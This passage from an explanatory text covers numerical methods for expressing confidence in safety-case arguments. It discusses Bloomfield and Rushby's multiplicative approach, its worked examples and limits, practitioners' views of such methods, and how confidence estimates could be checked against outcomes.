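| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Largest value | 0.90 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The choice of formula can therefore matter far more than the figures put into it. An author who wants a high number has an incentive to describe the evidence as independent, so reviewers should check that claim most carefully.

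The new method changes very little for a substitution step. It multiplies confidence in the subclaim by confidence in the side-claim, with an optional factor for doubt about the inference itself. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, 0.8 for the subclaim, 0.9 for the side-claim and 0.95 for the inference give 0.684. The past-losses argument still yields at most 0.45. The new method doesn't raise confidence in the seven-day claim either. Revising the safety case depends on having detected the attack, and removing the system depends on both, so Bloomfield and Rushby consider the product exactly right there and get about 22%.

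Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim works less well when combining different kinds of evidence. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% confidence that the methods are diverse and independent, which leaves 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, which would stand even if the two methods overlapped completely. The multiplication is easier to defend in a substitution step, because a false side-claim usually breaks the only link between the evidence and the conclusion.

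Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but they support it with their own worked examples, the kind of evidence Graydon and Holloway found insufficient. They recommend the numbers mainly for comparing arguments, finding weaknesses and deciding where more effort would help. The past-losses table works well for this, since an analyst can conclude from it that they should stop collecting loss data and study the side-claim, and would conclude the same if the 0.5 were 0.4 or 0.6.

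In interviews cited by Barrett and colleagues, 13 of 19 people who work with safety cases viewed numerical methods negatively, five had no clear opinion and one favoured them. Some doubted that a single number could capture qualitative evidence, or that the results would be trustworthy. The one supporter had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates for them.

Confidence expressed in words can also be misunderstood. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that officials planning the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to a major strategic failure. The interviews record opinions but do not test their accuracy. One could test accuracy directly by collecting many claims to which assessors had given, say, 90% confidence and counting how many turned out to be true. This would be feasible for claims such as "this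 program has no unreachable code", which later inspection can refute, but much harder for claims about rare catastrophes.
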